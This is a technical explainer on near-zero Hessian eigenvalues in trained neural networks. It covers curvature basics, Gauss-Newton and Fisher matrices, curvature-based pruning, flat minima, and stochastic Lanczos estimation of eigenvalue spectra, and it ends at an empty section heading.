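# Near-zero Hessian eigenvalues in trained neural networks and the flat subspaces they reveal

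## Loss curvature, eigenvalues and flat directions

Training a neural network adjusts its weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures its errors. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes how the loss curves around the point where training stops. In trained deep networks, a few eigenvalues of the Hessian are large and a great many are close to zero. Moving the weights a short way along the eigenvectors with near-zero eigenvalues therefore barely changes the loss, while moving them the same distance along the few with large eigenvalues raises it steeply.

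Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes a persistent pattern in the spectrum, or full set of eigenvalues, of trained models. A large cluster of eigenvalues, called the bulk, lies near zero, and a few large ones are called the outliers. Much of the interest in the bulk is practical, because engineers want to merge networks, correct them or teach them new tasks without degrading what they already do. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* that the flat region around a trained network offers a principled basis for such changes. How much freedom it offers depends on how far the flatness extends and on what else changes as the weights move through it.

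### Weights, loss and curvature

A network's P weights form a point w in P-dimensional space. Even the three-layer image classifier trained in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026), which is small by current standards, has 410,880 weights. The training data consist of N examples, each an input with a target output. The loss L(w) is the average over these examples of a penalty for the difference between the network's output and the target. Two penalties are common. Squared error is half the squared distance between output and target. Softmax cross-entropy, the standard choice for classifiers and language models, converts the outputs into probabilities with the softmax function and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer.

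The gradient g is the list of the P first derivatives of the loss. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, and training repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way, usually using an estimate of g from a small batch of examples. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the curvature distinguishes one direction from another.

The Hessian is a P-by-P matrix that describes that curvature. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. For the 410,880-weight classifier, the matrix has about 169 billion entries. Because the matrix is symmetric, it has P mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only scales. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction.

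Taylor's theorem connects these quantities to the loss itself. For a small step d away from w,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀ(Hessian)d.

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the first-order term drops out. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ therefore raises the loss by about ½λs². A step of 0.1 raises it by about 0.5 if λ is 100 and by about 0.0000005 if λ is 0.0001. A step in any other direction is a sum of steps along the eigenvectors, and to second order the increases in loss from those steps add up.

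A sharp direction has large curvature, and a flat direction has curvature near zero. The flat subspace is the span of all directions with curvature below a chosen threshold. Huang and colleagues, for instance, set the threshold between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ times the largest eigenvalue, depending on the experiment.

### A network with two weights

A simple example has two weights, a and b, and the output ab. With a target of 1 and squared error, the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. Every point with ab = 1 has zero loss, and these points form a curve in the (a, b) plane. The curve contains (1, 1) and other minima with different curvature.

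Differentiating once gives the gradient, whose two components are (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a. Differentiating again gives the Hessian:

- first row: b², 2ab − 1
- second row: 2ab − 1, a²

At (1, 1) all four entries equal 1. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), so the direction in which both weights increase equally has eigenvalue 2. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so the direction in which one weight increases and the other decreases by the same amount has eigenvalue 0.

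A step of length 0.1 along the sharp direction increases each weight by 0.1/√2, or about 0.0707. The output rises to about 1.1464 and the loss to 0.0107. The second-order expansion predicts a loss of ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01, which is about 7 percent too low.

Along the flat direction the loss rises slightly, although the expansion predicts no change. After a step of length s the output is (1 + s/√2)(1 − s/√2) = 1 − s²/2. The error is s²/2, so the loss, which is half the squared error, is s⁴/8. For s = 0.1 that is 0.0000125, between 800 and 900 times smaller than the loss after the same step along the sharp direction. Doubling the step multiplies the loss by a little over four along the sharp direction and by sixteen along the flat one.

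The loss grows as the fourth power of the step length because the curve ab = 1 bends. The flat direction is only the curve's tangent at (1, 1), so a straight step of length s leaves the curve by an amount proportional to s², which the loss then squares. Kühn and Rosenow give a similar example with a circular valley, the loss (x² + y² − 1)². At the minimum (1, 0), the curvature along the y axis is zero, and a step of length s in that direction raises the loss by exactly s⁴. A zero eigenvalue therefore implies a nearly constant loss only for small steps. To account for this, Huang and colleagues take a small step in the flat subspace, then a few steps of gradient descent to undo the drift, and recompute the flat subspace when the drift grows too large.

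### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual term

Two different things can make a loss curve. The penalty curves as a function of the outputs, and the outputs curve as functions of the weights. Applying the chain rule twice separates them:

Hessian = (1/N) Σₙ JₙᵀAₙJₙ + (1/N) Σₙ Σⱼ rₙⱼKₙⱼ.

The sums over n run over the training examples and the sum over j runs over the network's outputs. The factors are these:

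- Jₙ is the Jacobian, a table with one row per output and one column per weight, whose entries are the rates at which each output changes with each weight on example n.
- Aₙ is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalty with respect to the outputs. For squared error it is the identity matrix.
- rₙⱼ is the slope of the penalty with respect to output j. For squared error it is the output minus the target.
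- Kₙⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of output j with respect to the weights.

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, and the second is the residual term. To first order, a step d changes the outputs on example n by Jₙd, so dᵀGd measures how much the step moves the outputs, weighted by Aₙ. When the penalty is convex in the outputs, as both common penalties are, dᵀGd is never negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues. G is also the Hessian we would get by replacing the network with its linear approximation and keeping the penalty unchanged.

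The residual term contains the factor rₙⱼ, so it is zero when the outputs fit the labels exactly. With softmax cross-entropy, an exact fit is impossible because the probability of the correct answer is always below 1, but the term shrinks as the fit improves.

In the two-weight network, G has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and the residual term is (ab − 1) times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). At (1, 1) the residual term is zero, so G is the whole Hessian. At (0, 0) the Jacobian is zero, so G is zero and the residual term is the whole Hessian, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The gradient is also zero there, but the point is a saddle, and the loss falls if both weights grow together. Someone who looked only at G would conclude that the loss is flat in every direction around this point.

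For the common penalties, G is also the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters. To compute it, one draws labels from the network's own predicted probabilities, multiplies the gradient of each label's log-probability by its own transpose, and averages over draws and inputs. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that the two matrices coincide when the penalty is the negative logarithm of a probability and the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal and the multinomial. Aₙ then does not depend on the label, so it makes no difference whether the labels come from the data or from the model. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) contains a short proof.

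Squared error satisfies the condition when the network's outputs are treated as the means of a normal distribution with fixed variance. Softmax cross-entropy also satisfies it, provided the softmax is treated as part of the penalty and the raw scores as the network's outputs. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) derive both cases in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. A network that predicts a variance as well as a mean can fail the condition. Martens shows that when the outputs are the mean and the log-variance, the penalty is not convex in them, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is undefined even though the Fisher matrix is well defined.

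A third matrix, the "empirical Fisher", is often also called the Fisher. It uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model, so it takes little computation, but Martens warns that it is in general neither the Fisher nor the Gauss-Newton matrix. In the two-weight network, the fit at (1, 1) is perfect and the gradient is zero, so the empirical Fisher is zero and every direction looks flat, including the one with curvature 2.

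### Keeping the loss and keeping the function

A weight change is loss-preserving if it keeps the average penalty the same. It is also function-preserving if it keeps every output the same, in which case the loss stays the same whatever the labels are. In the two-weight network, moving from weights with ab = 0.9 to weights with ab = 1.1 leaves the loss at 0.005 but changes the output by 0.2. Doubling a and halving b changes neither the loss nor the output. With many examples, there are more ways to change the outputs while preserving the loss, since a worse answer on one example can offset a better answer on another.

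When a network fits its training data perfectly under squared error, a step that leaves the loss unchanged also leaves the outputs on the training inputs unchanged, because zero loss allows only one output for each input. Otherwise, the outputs can change while the loss stays the same, so the choice of matrix matters. The Hessian measures the curvature of the training loss, while the Gauss-Newton matrix G is closer to a measure of change in the function. Where G equals the Fisher matrix, ½dᵀGd approximates, for a small step d, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's predictions before and after the step, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Kühn and Rosenow add that G equals the Hessian of a loss whose targets are the network's own current outputs.

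Huang and colleagues freeze a copy of the trained network and define a loss as half the average squared distance between the copy's outputs and those of the network as its parameters vary. This function-matching loss has its minimum, zero, at the trained parameters, so its gradient there is zero and its Hessian there has no negative eigenvalues, however imperfect the original training was.

Even this guarantee covers only the inputs in the average. A change that preserves the outputs on one set of images may alter them on another, unless it comes from a symmetry such as the rescaling of a and b, which works for every input. With softmax cross-entropy, adding the same constant to all the raw scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, and when the network is very confident, even sizeable changes in the scores hardly affect the probabilities. With two classes, the relevant curvature is p(1 −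 p), where p is the probability of one class, which gives 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Some flatness in G therefore reflects confident predictions, even though the raw scores still change.

### How close training comes to a minimum

The second-order picture assumes the weights are at a minimum, but training seldom reaches one exactly, and practitioners usually stop after a fixed number of steps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the small image datasets that were long the standard tests, gradients often came close to zero by the end. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, notes that training on large datasets with few passes behaves differently, and shows that the gradient norm of a language model with 120 million weights more than doubled towards the end of the run. Defazio traces the rise to an interaction between the learning-rate schedule and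 weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. A corrected form of weight decay largely removed the rise.

Those are gradients from batches of examples, and sampling noise inflates them, so they do not show how large the true gradient is. Curvature along the path of training gives a separate check on whether the network is at a minimum, where no direction curves downward. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested at each step whether the loss on the current batch curved upward or downward between the previous weights and the new ones. On average it curved upward for CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2, switched back and forth for the language model BERT, and curved downward throughout training on ImageNet images. The upward cases are weak evidence of a minimum, because the test covers only the direction in which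 training is moving.

Stopping early changes the small eigenvalues more than the large ones. If training of the two-weight network stops at (0.9, 0.9), the output is 0.81 and the loss is about 0.018. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 1.43 and 0.19, while G has 1.62 and 0. The direction that was flat at the minimum now has curvature 0.19, which equals the remaining error and comes entirely from the residual term. Kühn and Rosenow prove more generally that a symmetry of the network's function gives G a zero eigenvalue at any weights, but is guaranteed to give the Hessian one only where the gradient is zero.

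The residual term can also make eigenvalues negative, which cannot happen at a minimum. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates very large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's open 120-billion-weight model on short Wikipedia passages, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on that text.

A quadratic expansion can still be useful away from a minimum, because it can include the gradient term. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested how long such an expansion remains accurate. They trained a language model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and saved a copy after every tenth of the run. From each copy, they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss with G as its curvature. Late in training, the approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10 percent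 for stretches of up to a tenth of the run. In the first half, it stayed that accurate for less than 2 percent of the run at every batch size they tried, and often failed almost immediately.

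## The first measurements, on small networks

Researchers used small curvature long before anyone had measured the full Hessian spectrum of a trained network. Around 1990, training data were scarce, and networks with too many weights tended to fit noise in the data. One remedy was to train a large network and then delete the weights it didn't need, which researchers could identify using second derivatives of the loss.

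### Deleting weights by their curvature

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), define the saliency of a weight as the rise in the loss when that weight is fixed at zero. Testing thousands of weights one at a time would have taken too much computation, so they predicted the rise from the second-order expansion. Deleting weight wₖ is a step of length |wₖ| along that weight's own axis, which gives

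saliency of weight k = ½ hₖₖ wₖ²,

where hₖₖ, the kth diagonal entry of the Hessian, is the curvature along the axis. A weight of 0.05 with curvature 10 has a saliency of 0.0125, ten times that of a weight of 0.5 with curvature 0.01. Deleting the smallest weights first, the usual practice, would remove the wrong one.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss stays nearly quadratic as a weight is moved to zero. It also leaves out the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, so the predicted increase in loss from deleting several weights is the sum of their separate increases. Using only the diagonal saved a lot of computation, because the full matrix for the network of about 2,600 weights had 6.5 million entries, while computing the diagonal took about as much work as computing a gradient.

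Le Cun and colleagues' network read digits, many of them from handwritten zip codes on envelopes, and was trained on about 9,300 examples. The predicted loss matched the actual loss until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30 percent, after which the terms left out of the prediction began to matter. When they retrained the network after the deletions, its error stayed almost the same even with 60 percent of the weights gone. They also used the saliencies to remove an entire layer from an older network with 10,000 weights. Its squared error on the training set rose tenfold, but it misclassified fewer test digits.

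Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), objected to the diagonal assumption. Every Hessian they had examined had large off-diagonal entries, so deleting one weight changed the best values of the others. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, finds the step that sets weight q to zero and raises the quadratic loss least, with all the other weights free to adjust:

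saliency of weight q = w_q² / (2 [Hessian⁻¹]_qq).

For a diagonal Hessian this reduces to the earlier formula. But a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse, and Hassibi and Stork remarked that the Hessian is normally degenerate, especially before much pruning. They therefore dropped the residual term, which left the Gauss-Newton matrix, and added a constant between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ to its diagonal. They then built up the inverse in one pass through the training data.

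Their method was the only one that deleted the right weight in every trial from a nine-weight network trained on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. On three small logic benchmarks, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. It also cut a network that had learned to pronounce English text from 5,546 weights to 1,560 with one round of retraining, and the network's test error fell.

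Using the inverse Hessian can also give wrong predictions. In the two-weight network with output ab, every entry of the Hessian at (1, 1) is 1. With 0.0001 added to the diagonal, the formula predicts that deleting the weight a raises the loss by about 0.0001 if b is raised to about 2. But the output then drops to zero and the loss is 0.5. The step is about 1.4 long and follows the flat direction far beyond the range where the quadratic expansion holds. Hassibi and Stork meant the added constant to discourage such jumps, but a constant of the size they used is too small in this example.

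### Learning speed and the first spectra

Other work of the period studied curvature because it limits how fast a network learns. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining distance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. Gradient descent diverges if η exceeds 2/λ, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step size for every direction. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 and η is 0.01, a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 needs almost 7,000 steps to cover half the distance.

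*Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, 1991) calculated the whole Hessian spectrum analytically for a simple model and used it to derive the model's learning time. *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors* (LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter, 1992) estimated the leading eigenvalues without computing the matrix, to choose the step size. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) showed that most classical second-order methods are impractical for large networks. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) lists the measurements in *Efficient Backprop* among the early histograms that showed a bulk of eigenvalues and a few large outliers.

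### Flat minima and simple networks

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, treated flatness as a sign that a network would do well on new data. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error is small and all weight vectors give almost the same function. This is a stronger condition than near-zero curvature at a point, because both the loss and the function must stay nearly the same across a whole region.

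Their argument is about how many bits it takes to write down the weights. A weight that can vary by 0.1 without consequence needs between six and seven fewer bits than one that must be right to within 0.001. By the minimum description length principle, the hypothesis with the shortest description is the least likely to have memorised noise, so networks at flat minima should overfit less.

To turn this into a training method, they define a box around the weights with sides parallel to the weight axes. The box extends along each axis as far as the weights can move while the outputs stay within a tolerance. The larger its volume, the fewer bits the weights need, so they add to the training error a penalty that grows as the box shrinks. The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, but the amount of computation is of the same order as in ordinary training.

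In one experiment, networks were trained on 200 points, some with wrong labels, and the lowest achievable test error was 9.27 percent. Over ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and flat-minimum search at most 0.25 points above it. In another experiment, networks predicted weekly movements of the German stock index on 100 test points, with a score of 100 meaning that every movement was predicted correctly. Flat-minimum search averaged 21.3, against 13.0 for weight decay and 10.7 for a modified Optimal Brain Surgeon. The stock networks started with only nine hidden units, and a single test period of 100 weeks is weak evidence for a general rule.

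Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledged that boxes aligned with the weight axes may underestimate the flat region. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), if the output is allowed to change by 0.1, the box extends only about 0.05 in each direction, even though the function is identical along the entire infinite curve ab = 1.

Curvature has a different weakness as a measure of simplicity, because it can differ between weights that compute the same function. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) do so, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2 at the first and 4.25 at the second. Laurent Dinh and colleagues used rescalings of this kind in 2017 to argue that sharp minima can generalize as well as flat ones. The box is a better measure in this example. From (1, 1) to (2, ½), its side along a doubles and its side along b halves, so its volume is unchanged to first order.

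### Exact spectra of networks with up to a few thousand weights

Earlier work had not established how many directions in a trained network are flat. To find out, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed the Hessian exactly in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*. They used a method Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, which multiplies the Hessian by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a few gradients. Multiplying by a vector with 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere gives column j, so P products, one for each parameter, give the whole matrix. Standard routines then find its eigenvalues. Storing the matrix took so much memory that they could study only small networks.

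The first experiments trained networks to classify 1,000 MNIST digits. Each network had one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network with two hidden units has 1,600 parameters, and one with ten has 7,960. After gradient descent on all the images at once, most eigenvalues of the Hessian were at or very near zero, and adding hidden units increased the concentration near zero.

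A second experiment used points in the plane, drawn from two Gaussian clusters centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The networks had two hidden layers and 18, 74, 162, 282 or 434 weights. At every size, two eigenvalues were clearly separated from the bulk, and the extra weights added only eigenvalues at or near zero. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error gave the same pattern.

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun then spread the clusters out so that they overlapped more, and the top two eigenvalues grew markedly. They had trained one network more than 5,000 times from different random starting points to measure the variation due to chance, and the growth exceeded that variation. The overall size of the weights was similar in each case, so larger weights alone could not explain the growth either. They concluded that the bulk depends on the size of the network and the outliers depend on the data.

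### Counting outliers against classes

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, tested that division with more classes. They drew data from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units, which had between 4,022 and 5,510 weights. They reasoned that if examples within a class resemble one another, there should be about one large eigenvalue per class. In the example they plotted, the number of large eigenvalues equaled the number of classes.

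Their fuller results are less tidy, partly because the count depends on the cutoff between outliers and bulk. One rule places the cutoff by eye at the bend in the sorted eigenvalues, and another places it at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. The table gives the counts for networks trained by gradient descent on the full dataset, including some with tanh units, whose output is a smooth S-shaped function of the input.

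| Classes | Weights | ReLU, cutoff by eye | ReLU, largest gap | Tanh, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,022 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4,115 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 4,270 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 | 4,580 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| 50 | 5,510 | 49 | 50 | not reported |

With the cutoff chosen by eye, the number of outliers was within one of the number of classes in 13 of their 15 ReLU runs, including those trained on small batches. In the other two, they counted 7 outliers for 5 classes and 15 for 10. The tanh networks do not follow the rule at all by the largest-gap count. The evidence supports a rough correspondence between outliers and classes for ReLU networks on well-separated synthetic clusters, but choosing the cutoff by eye could let the expected answer influence the count.

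They also trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images. The 120 largest eigenvalues had nearly the same profile at every size. A small convolutional network trained with batches of 512 images had the same number of outliers as one trained with batches of 10, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, but its top eigenvalues were larger.

In both papers, some eigenvalues were still negative even after the loss had almost stopped falling, so the networks had not strictly reached a minimum. Sagun and colleagues found that these eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the outliers, and that they made up about the same share of the spectrum as the network grew. Only the residual term can produce negative eigenvalues, so Sagun and colleagues took the small values as a sign that this term was small, assuming it does not push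 eigenvalues mostly upward.

### Doubts about isolated minima

At the time, proofs that gradient descent finds minima often assumed a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues, an assumption that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun had shown to be false for their networks. The many near-zero eigenvalues also cast doubt on the picture of solutions as separate basins. Sagun and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one by gradient descent and one on small batches, and evaluated the loss along the straight line between them during training. The loss stayed flat along the line even as the copies moved apart. For copies with different starting weights, the loss along the line also fell during training, but its profile was less flat.

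Nitish Keskar and colleagues had argued in 2016 that large-batch training ends in narrow basins and small-batch training in wide ones that generalize better. Sagun and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000, then for 25,000 more with batches of 32. The loss jumped at the switch, as if the network were climbing out of a basin, and accuracy ended about 1 percent higher. But the loss had no barrier along the straight line between the two endpoints, so Sagun and colleagues concluded that both solutions lay in the same basin.

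Their design limits what can be concluded from this. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's function unchanged but moves its weights far away, so independently trained networks can appear separated by a barrier for that reason alone. Continuing a single run partly avoids the problem, but the second solution then starts from the first. The result shows that small-batch training could improve on a large-batch solution without leaving its basin. They described a connection between solutions from unrelated starts only as a possibility.

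### The limits of small networks

The exact method could not show whether these results held for networks in practical use. Papyan points out that the networks in the 2017 paper had thousands of weights, while standard image classifiers had tens of millions or more, and that nobody could assume the pattern would hold at that scale without a deeper explanation. Sagun and colleagues attributed part of the bulk to having more weights than training examples. Arjevani considers this explanation insufficient, having found the same bulk and outliers with far more data. Sagun and colleagues also left the effects of initialization and data preprocessing for separate study. In 2018 Papyan measured the spectra of full-size image classifiers and found the same bulk and outliers there.

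## Estimating the full spectrum of large networks

By 2018, standard image classifiers had ten million weights or more. The Hessian of a network that size has 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each, or half that if we store only one entry of each symmetric pair. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, estimated that storing the Hessian would take about 20 terabytes for a network with only 3.3 million weights. Finding all the eigenvalues is even harder, because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. It would take a billion times as long for ten million weights as for ten thousand.

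Researchers avoided both problems by estimating the distribution of the eigenvalues instead of computing each one. The estimate takes a few hundred products of the Hessian with a vector, and a program can compute each product without storing the matrix.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights w move. For a small number r and a vector v, the gradient at w + rv minus the gradient at w is therefore about r times the product of the Hessian and v. Dividing by r approximates the product using only two gradients. The result is inaccurate if r is too large, because higher-order terms become significant, or too small, because subtracting two nearly identical vectors loses most of the significant digits.

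Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, removed this trade-off by taking the limit as r goes to zero analytically. The Hessian-vector product is then exactly the derivative of the gradient with respect to r at r = 0. A program that computes a gradient is a sequence of sums, products and simple functions, so we can differentiate it line by line, tracking how fast each quantity changes as the weights move along v.

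In the two-weight network, the gradient is (eb, ea), where e = ab − 1 is the error. If the weights move along v = (v₁, v₂), the error changes at the rate e′ = bv₁ + av₂, and the gradient changes at the rate (e′b + ev₂, e′a + ev₁), which is the Hessian-vector product. At a = b = 1 the error is zero. Moving along (1, 1) gives e′ = 2 and the product (2, 2), while moving along (1, −1) gives e′ = 0 and the product (0, 0). Both products match those computed earlier from the full matrix.

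A benchmark on the ICLR Blogposts site timed Hessian-vector products for ResNet-34, which is an image classifier, and for two transformers, one for images and one for text. With the JAX library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. With PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the transformers, perhaps because the part of the library that computes these products was new and could not yet use PyTorch's compiler. Each product for the loss on a whole dataset requires a pass through all the training examples.

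### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

Pearlmutter had already suggested using Hessian-vector products to sample the eigenvalue spectrum. The method researchers adopted for large networks combines these products with a 1960s result from numerical analysis. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) describes it as follows, where m is the number of steps and k is the number of random vectors, or probes.

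1. Draw a random vector v with P independent, normally distributed entries and scale it to length 1. If we split v into components along the P eigenvectors, each squared component averages 1/P, so on average every eigenvalue counts equally.
2. Set q₁ = v and run the Lanczos recurrence. At step j, multiply the Hessian by qⱼ. Record the overlap of the result with qⱼ as αⱼ, subtract the parts of the result that lie along qⱼ and qⱼ₋₁, and record the length of the remainder as βⱼ. Dividing the remainder by βⱼ gives qⱼ₊₁.
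3. After m steps, put the α values on the diagonal of an m-by-m matrix T and the β values on the two diagonals next to it. All other entries are zero, so T is tridiagonal.
4. Find the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of T, which takes almost no time when m is about 100. Each eigenvalue θⱼ is a node. Its weight ωⱼ is the square of the first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights add up to 1.
5. Replace each node with a narrow Gaussian curve of area ωⱼ centred on θⱼ, and add up the curves.
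6. Repeat with k probes and average the results.

The nodes stand in for the P true eigenvalues. For every power i up to 2m − 1,

Σⱼ ωⱼθⱼⁱ = vᵀ(Hessian)ⁱv.

The right-hand side is the average of the ith powers of the true eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of v. Ninety nodes therefore reproduce the first 179 of these averages exactly, and no other 90-node rule can guarantee more. Such rules, which replace an integral with a weighted sum, are called *Gaussian quadrature*. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) traces the averaging over probes to work by Bai, Fahey and Golub in 1996.

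The Hessian of the two-weight network at (1, 1) has eigenvalues 0 and 2. Starting from the probe (1, 0), one step gives a single node at 1, which is the average of the eigenvalues but not an eigenvalue itself. After two steps, all four entries of T are 1, so the nodes are at 0 and 2 with weight ½ each, which matches the true spectrum. The probe (0.6, 0.8) also gives nodes at 0 and 2, but with weights 0.02 and 0.98, because it points almost along the sharp direction.

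In a network with millions of weights, these random errors cancel out across the bulk of the spectrum. Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019) argue in *Deep Curvature Suite* that a single probe is then enough. On an image classifier with 15.3 million weights, two different probes put the largest eigenvalue at 6.8885 and 6.8891 and gave nearly identical plots. The errors don't cancel for a lone outlier, because its height in a density plot depends on the probe's squared component along a single eigenvector. Even with ten probes, that height has a relative error of about 45 percent, although the outlier's position is precise. The height of an outlier is therefore a poor guide to how many eigenvalues it represents.

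### Validation and running time

Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network whose Hessian eigenvalues they could compute exactly. It had one hidden layer of 20 units and 15,910 weights, and was trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. They smoothed the exact eigenvalues with Gaussian curves of variance σ² = 0.00001 and compared the result with an estimate from 90 steps and 10 probes. The area between the two curves was about 0.0012, compared with 2 for densities that don't overlap. The estimate matched both the bulk, roughly between −0.2 and 0.4, and the outliers, which reached about 10.

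They also tested another method, which approximates the Gaussian curves directly with polynomials. With the same number of products, its artefacts hid almost all the detail of the spectrum. Approximations based on the diagonal of the matrix, like the one Le Cun and colleagues used to prune weights, also do badly. The *Deep Curvature Suite* paper describes a 1,000-row test matrix whose eigenvalues were drawn from ranges between −10 and 60, but whose diagonal entries all lay between 3.3 and 5.3.

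For large networks, Ghorbani and colleagues divided the data among many GPUs and added up the Hessian-vector products in double precision. They also removed every source of randomness, such as the order of the examples, because otherwise each Lanczos step would use a slightly different matrix. On CIFAR-10, 90 steps took about an hour on 10 GPUs. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, they took about 20 hours for ResNet-18 (more than 11 million weights) and about three days for Inception V3 (27 million). A single probe for ResNet-18 took about half as long as training the network.

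Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao kept all 90 Lanczos vectors in memory so that they could remove the overlap that rounding errors introduce between the vectors. Papyan, in parallel work, kept only three and accepted some spurious duplicate eigenvalues. Researchers have since estimated the spectra of language models with billions of weights.

### Spectra during training

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian spectrum through training for ResNets and for VGG networks, which lack shortcut connections between layers. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-32 with 460,000 weights and a VGG-11 with more than ten million. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the ResNet-32's spectrum at the start, but they disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1 percent of the run, and the shape of the spectrum settled. For the rest of training, more than 99.99 percent of its eigenvalues were close to zero, leaving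 fewer than 50 that were not.

Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the large eigenvalues shrank substantially after a learning rate cut at step 40,000, contrary to one hypothesis that lower learning rates lead to sharper minima. When they removed the shortcut connections from a ResNet, the eigenvalues moved closer to zero, even though two-dimensional pictures of the loss had suggested that these connections make it smoother.

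The outliers depended on batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. Without it, a few eigenvalues lay far outside the bulk, as in the small networks that Sagun and colleagues had measured, whereas with it the largest eigenvalues stayed much closer to the rest. This difference appeared in ResNet-32 and the VGG network on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The measure was the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the Kth largest, where K is the number of classes. This ratio does not change when all the eigenvalues scale together, so a change in the scale of the weights alone cannot explain the difference.

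Batch normalisation may speed up training by suppressing outlier Hessian eigenvalues, which limit the step size in every direction. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, the gradient lay almost entirely within the span of the ten sharpest directions, so each step moved the weights little in other directions. The gradient was nearly perpendicular to the line from the current weights to the final ones. With batch normalisation, the gradient was much less concentrated and pointed somewhat more towards the final weights.

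To test the explanation, they trained a ResNet-32 with batch normalization's mean and variance computed over the whole dataset instead of each batch. As they had predicted, the outliers came back and training became much slower, even though the largest eigenvalue was about the same as with per-batch statistics. The experiment supports their explanation but does not settle it, because training with whole-dataset statistics was so unstable that they recommend dividing the learning rate by 100, which can itself slow training.

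Ghorbani and colleagues added up the absolute values of all the Hessian eigenvalues of a converged ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, and found that those in a small interval around zero contributed almost 50 percent of the total. Tiny eigenvalues can contribute this much because there are so many of them. For example, ten million eigenvalues of 0.00001 add up to 100, the same as ten outliers of 10. The loss is nearly flat along each of these small-eigenvalue directions, but a random step has components along all of them. If the small eigenvalues are mostly positive, they account for about half of the average rise in loss from such a step.

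### What a spike at zero can hide

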